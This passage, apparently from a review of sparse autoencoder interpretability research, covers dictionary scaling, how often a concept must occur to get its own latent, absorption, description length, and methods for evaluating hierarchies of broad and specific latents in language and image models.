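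| Width | L0 | Squared error | Change in error | Loss recovered (zeros) | Loss recovered (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 | | 0.915 | 0.876 |
| 1,536 | 39.5 | 2.22 | −18% | 0.942 | 0.915 |
| 3,072 | 42.4 | 1.89 | −15% | 0.955 | 0.937 |
| 6,144 | 43.8 | 1.63 | −14% | 0.965 | 0.949 |
| 12,288 | 43.9 | 1.46 | −10% | 0.971 | 0.958 |
| 24,576 | 42.9 | 1.33 | −9% | 0.975 | 0.963 |
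| 49,152 | 42.4 | 1.21 | −9% | 0.978 | 0.967 |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 | −6% | 0.980 | 0.970 |

The last column replaces activations with the average activation vector instead of zeros. The average does less damage, so the same reconstructions score lower. These figures are not comparable with those of Bricken and colleagues, who set only the output of one MLP layer to zero, whereas in GPT-2 the zeros replaced everything the first layers had passed on.

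A dictionary 128 times as wide cut the squared error by 58%, and most of that gain came from the first three doublings. A long tail of rare concepts would produce this pattern. If the nth most common concept occurs with frequency proportional to 1/n, as words do under Zipf's law, the concepts ranked 1,001 to 2,000 occur about as often in total as those ranked 100,001 to 200,000. The same gain then requires a hundred times as many latents.

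*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reports clean scaling laws for both width and sparsity, and concludes that SAEs must be very large to recover all relevant features. But if the error followed a simple power law in width, each doubling of width would cut it by the same percentage, and in the GPT-2 series the cut shrank from 18% to 6%. All eight SAEs were trained on the same 300 million tokens, which may have been too few for the widest ones, or part of the error may have a cause that extra latents do not remove.

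### How common a concept must be

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) counted concepts directly, using SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents trained on the middle layer of Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet. Each SAE explained at least 65% of the variance with fewer than 300 latents active on an average token.

"Scaling Monosemanticity" checked whether a dictionary had a latent for a concept by giving Claude 3 Sonnet a short prompt, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and taking the five most active latents on the last token. Claude wrote a description of what each latent responds to, and a person judged whether the description singled out the concept. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough when asked, but the largest dictionary had latents for only about 60% of them.

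Templeton and colleagues then examined chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, with 100 to 200 single-word names in each group. Frequent names nearly always had a latent, while rare ones seldom did. A concept had an even chance of having a latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents, which are those that fired at least once in a sample of 10 million tokens. About 65% of the latents in the largest dictionary were dead, which left 12 million, so a concept needed to occur roughly once in 12 million tokens to have an even chance. When the researchers rescaled frequency by the number of live latents, the curves relating frequency to the chance of having a latent nearly coincided for the three dictionaries. By the same rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens requires about a billion live latents.

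This could be due to the SAE or the network. The text used to train the SAEs closely resembled Claude's training text, so a concept that was rare in one was rare in the other, and the experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

The count of covered concepts also depends on how the latents are described. *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity* objects to naming latents after their strongest examples, because the "Golden Gate Bridge" latent is active mostly on text unrelated to the bridge. A concept may therefore count as covered because of a latent that usually responds to something else.

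A concept without its own latent may still be present in the reconstruction. Templeton and colleagues give the example of a latent for large cities that are not capitals and another for places in New York state, which together specify New York City. Their count would treat New York City as missing, because neither latent alone singles it out. A compositional dictionary would therefore do badly on this measure even if it described every city correctly. A probe trained to identify the city from the reconstruction could show whether the dictionary builds the concept from parts or loses it.

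Later work supports the role of frequency with different tests. Korznikov and colleagues found the same role in artificial data whose features they knew. Leask and colleagues used novel latents to show that wider dictionaries add information in GPT-2. None of these studies repeats the count of named concepts on a newer model.

### Continuous features

A wide dictionary might also spend its latents on common features instead of rare ones. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat training as a choice of how many latents to give each feature. If feature i occurs on a share pᵢ of inputs and costs Lᵢ(n) when it has n latents, the SAE minimises

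Σ pᵢ Lᵢ(nᵢ)

with a fixed total of N latents. The model assumes that each latent serves one feature and that different features occupy perpendicular parts of the activation space, which rules out absorption and merging.

One latent is enough for a feature that is either present or absent, because it lowers the loss from 1 to the sparsity penalty λ and a second latent would not lower it further. The best dictionary then has one latent for each of the N most frequent features, which agrees with the threshold Templeton and colleagues found.

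A feature manifold is a feature that takes a continuous range of values in several dimensions, such as a position on a circle. An SAE can reconstruct a circle with four latents, but it can lower its loss slightly by dividing the circle into eight or twenty-four arcs. Suppose such a feature occurs on 10% of inputs and its loss falls as n^(−0.1), where n is the number of latents assigned to it. Once it has 1,000 latents, one more still lowers the average loss by about 0.000005. A first latent for a feature that occurs once in 300,000 inputs would lower the average loss by less.

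Suppose the frequency of the ith feature falls as i^(−(1+α)), and the loss on each manifold falls as n^(−β), where n is the number of latents representing it. If β is greater than α, the number of features the SAE finds grows in proportion to its width, N. If β is smaller, the number grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)). With α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, an SAE with ten times as many latents finds 5.4 times as many features. In one simulation where only the most common feature was a manifold, an SAE with 100 million latents found 3 million features.

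Whether this happens in real SAEs depends on α and β, and neither is known. Michaud and colleagues suggest an α of about 0.5 to 0.7, based on how latent frequencies fall off in Gemma Scope. But their formula gives a slope of −(1 + α), so the slopes they measured, −0.57 and −0.74, would make α negative. They also warn that latent frequencies may differ from feature frequencies.

The evidence on β is more informative. On hollow spheres in six to eight dimensions, the loss of trained SAEs kept falling slowly as the dictionary grew to 10,000 latents, with a β of about 0.05. When the strength of the feature also varied, the loss stopped falling at about two latents per dimension. This may be because the encoder's boundaries are flat, so a boundary that cuts off a narrow arc of a small circle cuts off a wider arc of a larger one. Features in real networks seem to vary in strength, and Michaud and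 colleagues consider this the strongest argument against the worry.

If a manifold were finely divided, many latents would also point in almost the same direction. In Gemma Scope SAEs for one layer of Gemma-2-2B, few latents had such a close neighbour. Some dictionaries had 10 to 100 latents with a neighbour at a cosine above 0.97, but in the one dictionary the researchers examined, those neighbours were dead. An SAE for the image model Inception-v1 had many more close pairs, which may be duplicates.

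### Specialised dictionaries and the remaining error

If only one subject matters, a researcher can make its rare concepts more common in the training data instead of widening the dictionary. In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) used 9,200 tokens of physics papers to search a general collection of web text for similar passages. They gathered 13.9 million tokens and used them to continue training an SAE of 16,384 latents for the language model Gemma-2b. At the same L0, the model predicted words in new physics text better from this SAE's reconstructions than from those of an SAE that had continued training on the whole collection. Searching by meaning worked better than searching by shared keywords, especially on physics text of a different kind.

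To measure coverage of rare words, Muhamed and colleagues took the ten tokens each latent promotes most strongly and counted the distinct tokens across all latents. The specialised SAE covered many more rare tokens, often physics terms. This measures how the latents affect the output, so it does not show that a latent fires whenever the rare concept occurs.

They also changed the training loss to give more weight to inputs that the SAE rebuilds badly:

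L̃ = (1/t) log(mean of e^(tL))

For four inputs with losses of 1, 1, 1 and 5, the ordinary average is 2, while this tilted loss with t = 2 is about 4.3, close to the largest loss. Muhamed and colleagues argue that tilting encourages compositional latents. This is plausible because a dictionary without a latent for every rare concept can reduce its largest losses by representing those concepts as combinations of broader latents. The drawback is less precise control over individual concepts.

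Specialised SAEs, trained with the ordinary loss, also helped correct a biased classifier. The classifier had learned to identify professions from biographies of only male professors and female nurses, so it could rely on gender. Removing gender-related latents worked better with specialised SAEs than with general ones, and raised accuracy by 12.5% on the group with the lowest accuracy.

Researchers use "dark matter" to mean the part of the activations that SAEs fail to explain. Rare features may account for only some of it, though they are the usual explanation. Delisle and Tan cite a finding by Engels and colleagues that a linear function of the activations can predict much of an SAE's error. For example, if an SAE's reconstructions were all 10% too short but otherwise correct, its error would be one tenth of the activation vector, and adding latents for rare concepts would not correct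 it. An L1 penalty causes this kind of shortfall because it penalizes large latent activations.

Delisle and Tan found that SAEs with 64 active latents left 12% to 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. Removing the dominant direction before training and adding it back afterwards reduced this error by 34% in Qwen-2.5-7B, but by only 1% to 5% in the other models they tested. Most of the error therefore has a cause other than the dominant direction.

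### Broad and specific latents on the same input

None of these measures distinguishes broad latents from specific ones. A dictionary could explain 70% of the variance with combinations of the two, or with specific latents alone. To tell these cases apart, one can sort the inputs into four groups by whether they activate both broad and specific latents, only broad ones, only specific ones, or neither. The dictionary's joint coverage is the share of inputs in each group.

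Measuring the coverage of groups of latents is fairer than checking one latent at a time. Bricken and colleagues noticed that their main latent for Arabic script did not fire on the prefix "al-", the Arabic equivalent of "the", but another Arabic-script latent fired in exactly those places. The two together covered more of the script than either did alone.

However, absorption distorts the four shares. Suppose a dictionary has one latent for punctuation in general, one for commas and one for full stops. Commas make up 50% of punctuation marks, full stops 30%, and rarer marks without their own latents the other 20%.

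| Latents that fire | No absorption | Comma latent absorbs punctuation |
|---|---|---|
| Broad and specific | 80% | 30% |
| Broad only | 20% | 20% |
| Specific only | 0% | 50% |
| Neither | 0% | 0% |

Both columns describe the same network. Chanin and colleagues proposed measuring how much of the punctuation direction the active latents contribute. With that measure, the commas would be counted in the first row again.

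The result also depends on which latents count as broad. If a hundred broad latents each fired independently on 5% of inputs, more than 99% of inputs would activate at least one, whatever those latents represented. The researcher therefore needs a baseline, such as the same calculation with each latent's activations shuffled across inputs. The researcher also needs to count parent-child pairs, such as punctuation and comma, separately from independent pairs, such as physics text and comma.

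A more demanding version measures how much each group contributes. The researcher fits the activations using only the broad latents' directions, then only the specific ones, then both. If these fits explain 40%, 50% and 70% of the variance, then 20% requires the broad latents (70 − 50), 30% requires the specific ones (70 − 40), and either group can explain another 20%. The unexplained 30% should also be reported, because an input can activate both kinds of latent and still be reconstructed poorly. Repeating the calculation with loss recovered would show how much each group matters to the network's predictions.

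None of the studies of SAE coverage described here reports these shares for a language model. The nearest figure is from Zhang and Wang, who measured how much of the total latent activation on each input comes from the ten latents that fire most often. Across SAEs with 4,000 to 128,000 latents, the median was 7.8%, though in some SAEs it was over 30%. The thirty most frequent latents accounted for a median of 13%. A few frequent latents therefore account for a disproportionate amount of the activation, but most of it comes from other latents. Frequency is also only a rough guide to breadth, because a latent can fire often without having a recognisable meaning. Cao and colleagues found one such latent that was active on 20% of tokens.

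## What a mix of broad and specific features offers interpretation

Two dictionaries that cover the data equally well can take very different amounts of work to interpret. Separate latents for broad and specific properties should give a person fewer latents to learn and a choice of how much detail to see. One broad latent might also replace many narrow ones for detecting or changing a behaviour. The evidence for these benefits is uneven, and much of it comes from image models.

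### The length of a description

If three attributes have ten values each, a person who learns the thirty labels can read a thousand descriptions, provided each label means the same thing in all of them. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, call this property independent additivity, meaning that the explanation of several latents together is roughly the sum of their separate explanations. Without it, the reader of a dictionary with 25,000 latents would also have to consider about 312 million pairs of latents.

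They propose choosing between dictionaries by description length. This is the number of bits needed to send an input's latent activations to someone who has the decoder and can rebuild the network's activations from them. It is at most about

L0 × (B + log₂ D)

where D is the dictionary's width and B is the number of bits used for the strength of one latent. The term log₂ D is the cost of saying which latent is active. A lower L0 usually requires a larger D, so the sparsest description need not be the shortest.

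For an SAE on GPT-2 with 25,000 latents, an L0 of 65 and 7 bits for each strength, the formula gives 1,405 bits per token. Sending the network's 768 activations directly at the same precision takes 5,376 bits. A dictionary with one entry for every possible text of 128 tokens would have an L0 of 1. Ayonrinde and colleagues report 13,993 bits for it, but their formula gives only about 2,006 (7 + 1,999). The SAE's description is still the shortest of the three, although it loses 7% of the variance and the other two lose nothing.

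With three colours and three shapes, all equally common, and latents that are either on or off, the merged and compositional codes are the same length. Naming one of nine merged latents takes log₂ 9, or about 3.17 bits, and naming a colour and a shape takes log₂ 3 + log₂ 3, which is the same. The compositional dictionary's only advantage is that it has six entries to learn instead of nine. If the latents also varied in strength, and colour and shape always had the same strength, the merged code would be shorter because it would need one number for strength instead of two.

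A merged entry shortens the description when a pair is more common than it would be if colour and shape were independent. Unequal frequencies alone are not enough, since an efficient code can give shorter names to common colours and shapes. Suppose blue squares, red circles and green triangles each make up 25% of inputs, and the other six pairs share the remaining 25% equally. Each colour and each shape occurs in a third of inputs, so naming them separately still takes 3.17 bits on average, while naming the pair directly takes 2.65.

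Ayonrinde and colleagues make a similar comparison for two on-off features, counting the bits for each latent independently. Adding a third latent for the pair always lowers L0 but does not always shorten the description. If each feature occurs on 10% of inputs and the two are independent, the description takes 0.94 bits with two latents and 0.95 with three. The third latent starts to save bits when the pair occurs on about 2.5% of inputs, two and a half times the rate expected by chance. "The" is probably about as common in physics as in other subjects, so description length gives little reason to add a latent for "the" in physics text, whereas an L1 penalty favours one.

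Counting bits still undervalues a small dictionary, because the dictionary is sent only once and its length hardly matters with enough data. At 7 bits per number, three extra entries for GPT-2 take 16,128 bits. A saving of 0.52 bits per input offsets that after about 31,000 inputs, and SAE training uses hundreds of millions. But a person who must learn every entry and then reads a few hundred inputs would prefer the shorter dictionary.

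A parent latent and its child need a different code. For example, every bird is an animal, so a sender can leave out the bird latent's activation whenever the animal latent is off. The table applies this code to a parent that is on for 25% of inputs and a child that is on for 5%, the frequencies in the toy model of absorption.

| What the sender transmits | L0 | Bits per input |
|---|---|---|
| Animal and bird, independently | 0.30 | 1.10 |
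| Bird and "other animal", independently (absorption) | 0.25 | 1.01 |
| Animal, then bird only if animal is active | 0.30 | 0.99 |

Without the rule in the last row, absorption gives a description that is both shorter and sparser. Using a broad latent alongside a specific one gives a shorter description than absorption only if the dictionary makes the specific latent depend on the broad one, as gated SAEs do. Even then the saving is under 2%, and it disappears if the recipient knows that "bird" and "other animal" never occur together.

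Ayonrinde and colleagues trained SAEs directly on images of handwritten digits and compared combinations of width and sparsity that gave the same error. The sparsest SAEs learned latents that looked like whole digits, and the densest learned small fragments. SAEs in between gave the shortest description, and their latents looked like pen strokes that several digits share. A compositional code is supposed to shorten descriptions by reusing parts in this way, but the researchers judged the latents by eye, and they trained the SAEs on images rather than on a network's activations.

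Short explanations can help people predict a model's behaviour. *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks* (2021) showed people the features that an image classifier's last layer used for a class and asked which image the classifier would score highest for that class. They were right 63% of the time when the layer used few features and 36% of the time when it used many, compared with 33% for guessing. However, this comparison is about the number of features, and merged latents would also keep that number low.

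### Choosing a level of detail

A narrow dictionary can provide a summary, while a wide one can add detail. A researcher can find encoded data in a text with one base64 latent, but needs the finer latents to tell whether the data decodes to ordinary writing. Based on their stitching and meta-SAE experiments, Leask and colleagues recommend that researchers try several widths and use the one that suits the task.

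A drawback of this advice is that two people who choose different widths may explain the same behaviour differently and have no agreed way to decide between the explanations. Leask and colleagues offer no method for finding the right width in advance. A canonical set of units would settle such disagreements, which is part of the appeal of Bricken and colleagues' conjecture that every dictionary shows the same features at some resolution. Leask and colleagues doubt that larger SAEs will find such a set, but they are uncertain whether one exists and suggest looking for it by other methods. They studied two language models and no very large SAEs, and Grindrod considers their argument too preliminary to rely on. One reason to keep looking is that when Bushnaq and colleagues split weight matrices into parts, the number of parts they found hardly changed with the number available.

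A dictionary with both parents and children would make the choice of width less important, because a reader could start with the broad latents and look at their children only where needed. In one of Cao and colleagues' examples from their Tree SAE, a general latent splits into company names and then into finer groups. Latents with the same parent fired together less than 3% of the time, so they seem to divide their parent's inputs rather than repeat one another. But rare latents seldom fire together even when they are unrelated, so the low figure does not show that the divisions make sense.

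Readers can also view an ordinary SAE dictionary at several levels of detail. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* presents Concept Explorer, an interactive tool that arranges an SAE's latents by similarity and lets users move from large groups to small neighbourhoods. Winnicki (2026), in *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features*, turns the flat list of latents into a graph of the model's knowledge. Both methods organise latents after training, so a broad group may help readers navigate the dictionary even if the network has no feature for it.

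The hierarchies found so far are shallow. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* tested six SAE designs on image representations and linked latents that fired together into a graph. For an ordinary SAE on the image model CLIP, the graph included about a third of the 6,144 latents, and most of it had only two levels. Zaigrajew and colleagues' design, which nests levels of sparsity, gave the deepest graph, even though its loss rewards absorption in the toy model.

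### One broad latent in place of many

Someone who wants to find or suppress all punctuation would rather use one broad latent than a separate latent for each mark. This works only if the broad latent fires on every mark, which absorption can prevent. In SAEs trained on images, *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* also found "soft" absorption, in which the broad parent latent still fires, but more weakly. Matryoshka training reduced complete absorption but not soft absorption. A gated design kept parents active wherever their more specific children were, but the strengths of parent and child remained poorly correlated.

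With soft absorption, a detector that triggers only when the parent passes a threshold could miss the clearest instances of a child. But a weak parent is sometimes correct. A model's confidence that a picture shows an egg may be higher than its confidence that the egg came from a chicken, so according to the paper, parents should be at least as strong as their children on average, but not necessarily on every input.

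The paper argues that consistent firing matters more for steering, which means changing a model's activations to change its output, than for exploring a hierarchy. Exploring requires sensible groups, while steering through a parent that already has a clear meaning mainly requires the parent to be active, at the right strength, whenever its children are. The paper also suggests that a less sparse SAE with consistent activations could be more useful than a sparser one without meaningful structure.

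Steering through single latents already works in some image models. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) inserted an SAE between an image encoder and a language model. Strengthening one latent could make the model describe a panda that was not in the picture, or put shipwrecks into the titles of scientific articles it invented. These experiments steered single concepts, so they do not show that a parent latent could control all its children.

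In *Digging Deeper*, Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) tested corrections at several levels of a concept hierarchy. Their network predicts concepts that people can understand and then uses them to predict its answer, so a person can correct a concept and the network will recompute the answer. In one task, the network chose among twelve recipes based on computer-generated pictures of ingredients. The researchers supplied broad labels such as "contains fruit", then used an SAE with gated sub-dictionaries to look for ingredients, such as apples, and kinds of ingredient, such as red apples. They trained the final network on both the supplied and the discovered concepts. If a person corrects the network by marking an apple as present, it can also infer that fruit is present.

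Hill and colleagues measured how well the network ranked pictures containing a discovered concept above pictures without it, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfection scores 1. The network scored 0.80 for ingredients and 0.79 for kinds of ingredient. These scores exclude discovered concepts that matched nothing on a prepared list, so they overstate the quality of the full set. The network chose the right recipe 58% of the time, compared with 57% for a version with one discovered level and 63% for an ordinary network without concepts.

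Correcting the supplied broad concepts worked as well as it did in the shallower version. Correcting the discovered concepts was less reliable. It often raised accuracy across the five datasets, but some corrections had no effect and others lowered it, particularly in the recipe task. Hill and colleagues suspect that errors or biases in the discovered labels are the cause. If the network's "red apple" unit partly stands for something else, setting it to the correct value for red apples can introduce errors in the rest of the network.

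This network is also designed to compute its answers from concepts, unlike ordinary language models. For ordinary models, the closest result is still the experiment by Sakata and colleagues, who moved Paris from France to Germany by changing parent directions, without using an SAE.

### What people make of the graphs

Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CFM*, extract a graph of broad and specific concepts from an SAE for images. They link a possible parent i to a child j if the parent is active on most of the child's total activation:

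Cᵢⱼ = (sum of aⱼ where both are active) / (sum of aⱼ)

Here aⱼ is the child's activation on each patch of an image. A link requires Cᵢⱼ to be at least 0.75, and a child can have several parents. Suppose a child has activations of 4, 3, 2 and 1 on four patches. If the parent is inactive only on the weakest patch, Cᵢⱼ is 0.9 and the two are linked, but if it is inactive only on the strongest, Cᵢⱼ is 0.6 and they are not. The graph therefore tends to leave out pairs in which absorption stops the parent from activating where the child is most active.

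Wittenmayer and colleagues also assessed their graphs in a user study, which *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* lists among evaluations that each cover only one aspect of a hierarchy. People's judgements can show that a graph's links make sense to them. To show that the graph also helps people understand the network, researchers would need a further comparison, such as how well people predict the network's outputs with and without the graph.

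Another user study, in *ConceptViz* (2025), evaluated an interactive tool for finding latents that match a concept. Twelve computer science students with experience of language model research answered questions about the tool's components and usability. In one example from the paper, a user looking for a superhero latent found one that responded to superheroes' names and could be used to steer the model towards superheroes. A nearby latent also looked promising, but it responded to entertainment franchises such as Harry Potter and not to traditional heroes such as Hercules.

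### When the broad category misleads

A specific feature, such as "the" in physics texts, may predict the network's behaviour better than the two broad features it combines, "the" and physics text. A dictionary that mixes broad and specific features can include a specific latent for each such pair, so its size depends on how many pairs need one. If most do, it will be nearly as large as a local code.

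The network's categories may also differ from a person's. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* found that one broad latent in CLIP had children that included swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards. The researchers attribute this to CLIP's training on captions, where the word "pool" connects things that look different. Another latent grouped angels with birds, probably because of their wings and feathers.

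Such groups can show researchers connections they would have missed if they had fixed the categories in advance, such as CLIP's connection between billiard tables and water. But someone who used the "pool" latent to detect water would get billiard tables too. An odd group can also be an error, because some of the hierarchies joined latents that merely happened to fire together. To test whether the model really connects the two, a researcher could change the broad direction and see whether this changes how the model treats both swimming pools and billiard tables.

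### Features as parts of meaning

A more general objection is that features may have no meaning by themselves. Grindrod defends a form of holism according to which a language model captures a word's meaning through how close the word is to other words. On this view, two models of different sizes can represent the same meaning if the word has the same neighbours in both. The rival view is that a word's meaning is made up of features.

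He argues that an SAE's success at reconstruction does not prove the rival view. If someone printed every English word on its own sheet and cut each sheet into ten strips, many strips would be interchangeable. A small set of them could rebuild many words, but no strip would carry part of any word's meaning.

Grindrod also considers an older problem from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. If "red" means "coloured" plus whatever distinguishes red from other colours, the distinguishing part already picks out red things, so "coloured" seems redundant. The distinguishing part also doesn't seem to be a possible meaning on its own. The same problem arises for "comma" and "punctuation", since whatever distinguishes commas from other punctuation marks already identifies them.

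Actual latents do not look much like parts of meaning either. In a sentence from *Moby-Dick*, four latents accounted for nearly all the activation on "growing". One was for forms of "grow", one for the ending "-ing", one for the first person, and one for verbs involving the body. The "grow" latent supplied most of the word's core meaning, so the others could add little. A random sample from ordinary SAEs included latents for roofing materials and sports injuries. In a Matryoshka SAE, the early latents seemed more general, but the first group included one for data management, and the last group included one for the word "the". Grindrod concludes that features are units of meaning on a par with words, related to one another by similarity.

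The rival view sets a stricter standard than interpretation needs. A "royal" direction can be useful without being part of the meaning of "king", as long as later layers respond to it. The comparison with paper strips also fails here, because changing a parent direction changed the models' answers in the experiments of Sakata and colleagues. A punctuation direction is not redundant if a later layer treats all marks alike, because the layer can then read one direction instead of many. The part specific to commas may make no sense alone, so someone who adds it to the activations should add the punctuation direction too. Hill and colleagues' network does something similar when a correction to a child also updates its parent.

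Holism is more convincing as a description of SAE latents. In Grindrod's example of absorption, a latent for women's names comes to mean "women's names other than Lily", which nobody could learn by studying that latent alone. Its meaning therefore doesn't add independently to those of other latents, the property that keeps a compositional dictionary small. Links between parent and child latents would show some of these dependencies, which are missing from the flat dictionary that Grindrod criticises.

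One difficulty for holism is that a network of related meanings needs a countable set of members, but features are directions in a continuous space, so there is always another direction between any two. Grindrod replies that nothing meaningful should lie halfway between "salt" and "air conditioning systems", which suggests that meanings are mostly discrete, with exceptions such as how tall something must be to count as tall. A broad, continuous feature like height has no fixed list of specific features under it, and how finely to divide it depends on the task.

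## Evidence that goes beyond chosen examples

Papers on feature hierarchies often include a tree diagram of latents. For example, a latent for birds might sit at the top, with latents for particular kinds of bird below it, and the inputs that most activate each latent next to it. The diagram shows that at least one sensible-looking tree exists, but not how many trees the researchers looked through, whether the top latent fires on all the inputs that activate the latents below it, whether similar trees would appear by chance, or whether the network uses the broad feature.

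### What a picture of a tree leaves out

A dictionary of 6,144 latents has almost 38 million ordered pairs that could be parent and child. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) linked the latents of one such dictionary into a graph with about 3,000 links and 225 groups, each with a parent and its children. Even if only one group in ten made sense, there would be more than twenty good examples to choose from when making a figure.

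The inputs shown next to each latent can also hide absorption. If the "bird" latent never fired on owls, its strongest inputs would still be pictures of birds, and the figure could look the same.

Coincidence is easy to rule out for most pairs of latents. In this dictionary an average latent fires on about 1% of inputs, and two unrelated latents that rare will almost never look nested. The exceptions are pairs whose parent fires on most inputs. If a child fires on 20 inputs and a link requires the parent to be active on at least 18 of them, an unrelated latent that fires on 80% of all inputs would qualify as the parent about 21% of the time.

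Features that share a setting are harder to exclude. In one of the trees Grandien and colleagues found, the parent responded mainly to birds against an open sky, and its children included latents for the moon and for plants. These latents fire together far more often than chance would predict, but the moon and plants are not kinds of bird. Shuffling each latent's activations across inputs would therefore be too weak a control. A better control compares real families with made-up families of the same size. Zhang and colleagues did this with WordNet, comparing genuine groups, such as fruit with apple, banana and pear, against groups with randomly chosen members.

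Even a tree that passes these tests may describe only the data. Every picture of a tennis serve is a picture of tennis, so accurate latents for the two will be nested whether or not later layers respond to the broader one. To test whether a model responds to a broad feature, Zhang and colleagues added the shared direction of a word family to a language model's activations. The model then gave higher scores to the word for the parent category. Reversing the direction lowered those scores, and random directions had no such effect. The random directions served as a control, because any large enough change will disturb a model's output. The experiment shows that the model can respond to the broad direction, but not how often it relies on that direction in ordinary text.

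### Seven requirements and a worked example

Grandien and colleagues set out seven requirements for a hierarchy of latents:

- Each latent should stand for something a person can understand.
- A child should be more specific than its parent.
- Children of the same parent should be related to one another.
- The parent should be active whenever a child is (activation implication).
- Where both are active, the parent should usually be at least as strong as the child (activation dominance).
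- An active parent should often come with at least one active child (frequent refinement).
- The parent's strength should rise with that of its children (conditional correlation).

The researchers score these requirements without a list of correct answers. To measure how specific a latent is, they compute the average similarity between the embeddings of the images that activate it, giving more weight to stronger activations. An embedding is the vector that an image model assigns to an image. A latent for owls will score higher than one for birds, since pictures of owls resemble one another more. To measure the relation between siblings, they average the embeddings of the twenty images that activate each child latent most strongly, then compare those averages.

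The last four requirements concern activations on individual inputs. Write aₚ for the activation of the parent and a꜀ for that of a child:

implication = P(aₚ > 0 | a꜀ > 0)

dominance = P(aₚ ≥ a꜀ | aₚ > 0 and a꜀ > 0)

refinement frequency = P(at least one child active | aₚ > 0)

conditional correlation = ρ(aₚ, largest a꜀), over inputs with at least one active child

Here P is the share of inputs, and the vertical bar means "among inputs where". ρ is the Spearman correlation, which measures how similarly two lists are ordered, from −1 (opposite orders) to 1 (the same order).

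The following invented activations are for a parent latent for tennis and two children.

| Input | Tennis | Racket | Serve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 7 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| 4 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| 5 | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| 6 | 4 | 0 | 6 |
| 7 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The racket latent fires on four inputs and the tennis latent fires on all of them, so implication is 4/4, or 1. For serves it is 2/2, also 1. Dominance is 3/4 for rackets, because tennis is weaker than racket on input 5, and 1/2 for serves. Tennis is active on eight inputs, and six of them also activate a child, so refinement frequency is 6/8, or 0.75. Ranking those six inputs by tennis activation gives almost the reverse of ranking them by the strongest child's activation, and the conditional correlation is −0.94.

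The tennis latent weakens as the evidence for a racket or a serve gets stronger, even though this hierarchy is perfect when judged only by whether the parent fires. This is the soft absorption that Grandien and colleagues describe, and it resembles the partial absorption in toy models.

Low scores can have other causes, though. If a network represents "racket" twice as strongly as "tennis", even a dictionary that recovers both features exactly will score zero for dominance. If the two strengths vary independently, the correlation will be near zero even without absorption. A clearly negative correlation is better evidence, but attributing it to the dictionary would still require knowing the strengths of the network's own features.

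### Six kinds of dictionary on images

Grandien and colleagues trained six kinds of SAE on embeddings from CLIP and from DINOv2, an image model that learns from pictures without captions, and on activations from inside Gemma-4 E2B, a model that handles both text and images. The six were an ordinary TopK SAE, the two Matryoshka designs, the MP-SAE, the gated design of Muchane and colleagues, and EWG-SAE, which divides its latents into fixed groups with different sparsity penalties. All had about 6,144 latents, and the researchers trained each three times.

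For CLIP and DINOv2, they used 500,000 images to build the graphs and a separate 500,000 to score them. Gemma-4 produces 280 activation vectors per image, so for that model they used 50,000 images to build the graphs and 70,000 to score them. Because the two sets are separate, each link is tested on images that were not used to create it.

The gated SAE has a built-in tree. For the others, the researchers used the linking rule of Wittenmayer and colleagues but raised the threshold from 75% to 90% of the child's total activation. They left out latents that fired on fewer than 20 images, small isolated trees, and latents with very many children, which were often active on nearly everything. They also removed redundant links, so that a grandparent connects to a grandchild only through the parent.

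The table gives the average results for CLIP.

| SAE | Latents in the graph | Parents with children | Greatest depth | Latents at level 3 or below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 2,120 | 225 | 3.7 | 80 |
| EWG-SAE | 974 | 168 | 2.7 | 3 |
| Matryoshka, nested dictionaries | 1,012 | 99 | 3.0 | 2 |
| Matryoshka, nested sparsity | 3,341 | 1,372 | 5.7 | 1,147 |
| Gated sub-dictionaries | 6,137 | 361 | 2.0 | 0 |
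| MP-SAE | 0 | 0 | – | – |

Only the Matryoshka SAE with nested sparsity goes much beyond two levels, and its extra levels are less informative than they appear. About 1,700 of its latents had a sibling that fired together with them on more than half of the inputs where either fired, so many of the deeper links may connect near-duplicates. Parents and children differed clearly in specificity between the first and second levels, but only slightly below that.

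The gated SAE did worst on the measures of meaning. Its latents were about as coherent as random sets of images. Its parents were nearly always more specific than their children, which is well below chance, since a random graph would get half of its links the right way round. One parent responded to kitchens and living rooms, but its children had no clear connection to either, and the strongest images for one child had nothing recognisable in common. Muchane and colleagues reported better results with this design, but they trained it on a language model, so the two findings do not directly conflict.

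The ordinary TopK SAE did much better on meaning. Its children were usually more specific than their parents, and siblings were related. However, its parents and children had inconsistent strengths, and when a parent was active, its children rarely were. The Matryoshka SAE with nested sparsity combined specific latents with their parents more often and more consistently. The version with nested dictionaries learned mostly abstract latents, with no clear difference in specificity between parents and children.

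In every SAE design that produced a graph, the average conditional correlation was above zero, but a substantial number of groups showed soft absorption, where the parent weakened as its children grew stronger. The main trends were the same for all three image models, which suggests that these trends depend more on SAE training than on the choice of network.

### How much depends on building the graph

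The 90% rule guarantees that most links score well on activation implication, so a high score there is not independent evidence. The scores for specificity, similarity, dominance and correlation are better tests because the rule does not require them to be high. Changing the threshold altered the size of the graphs but mostly preserved the ranking of the designs.

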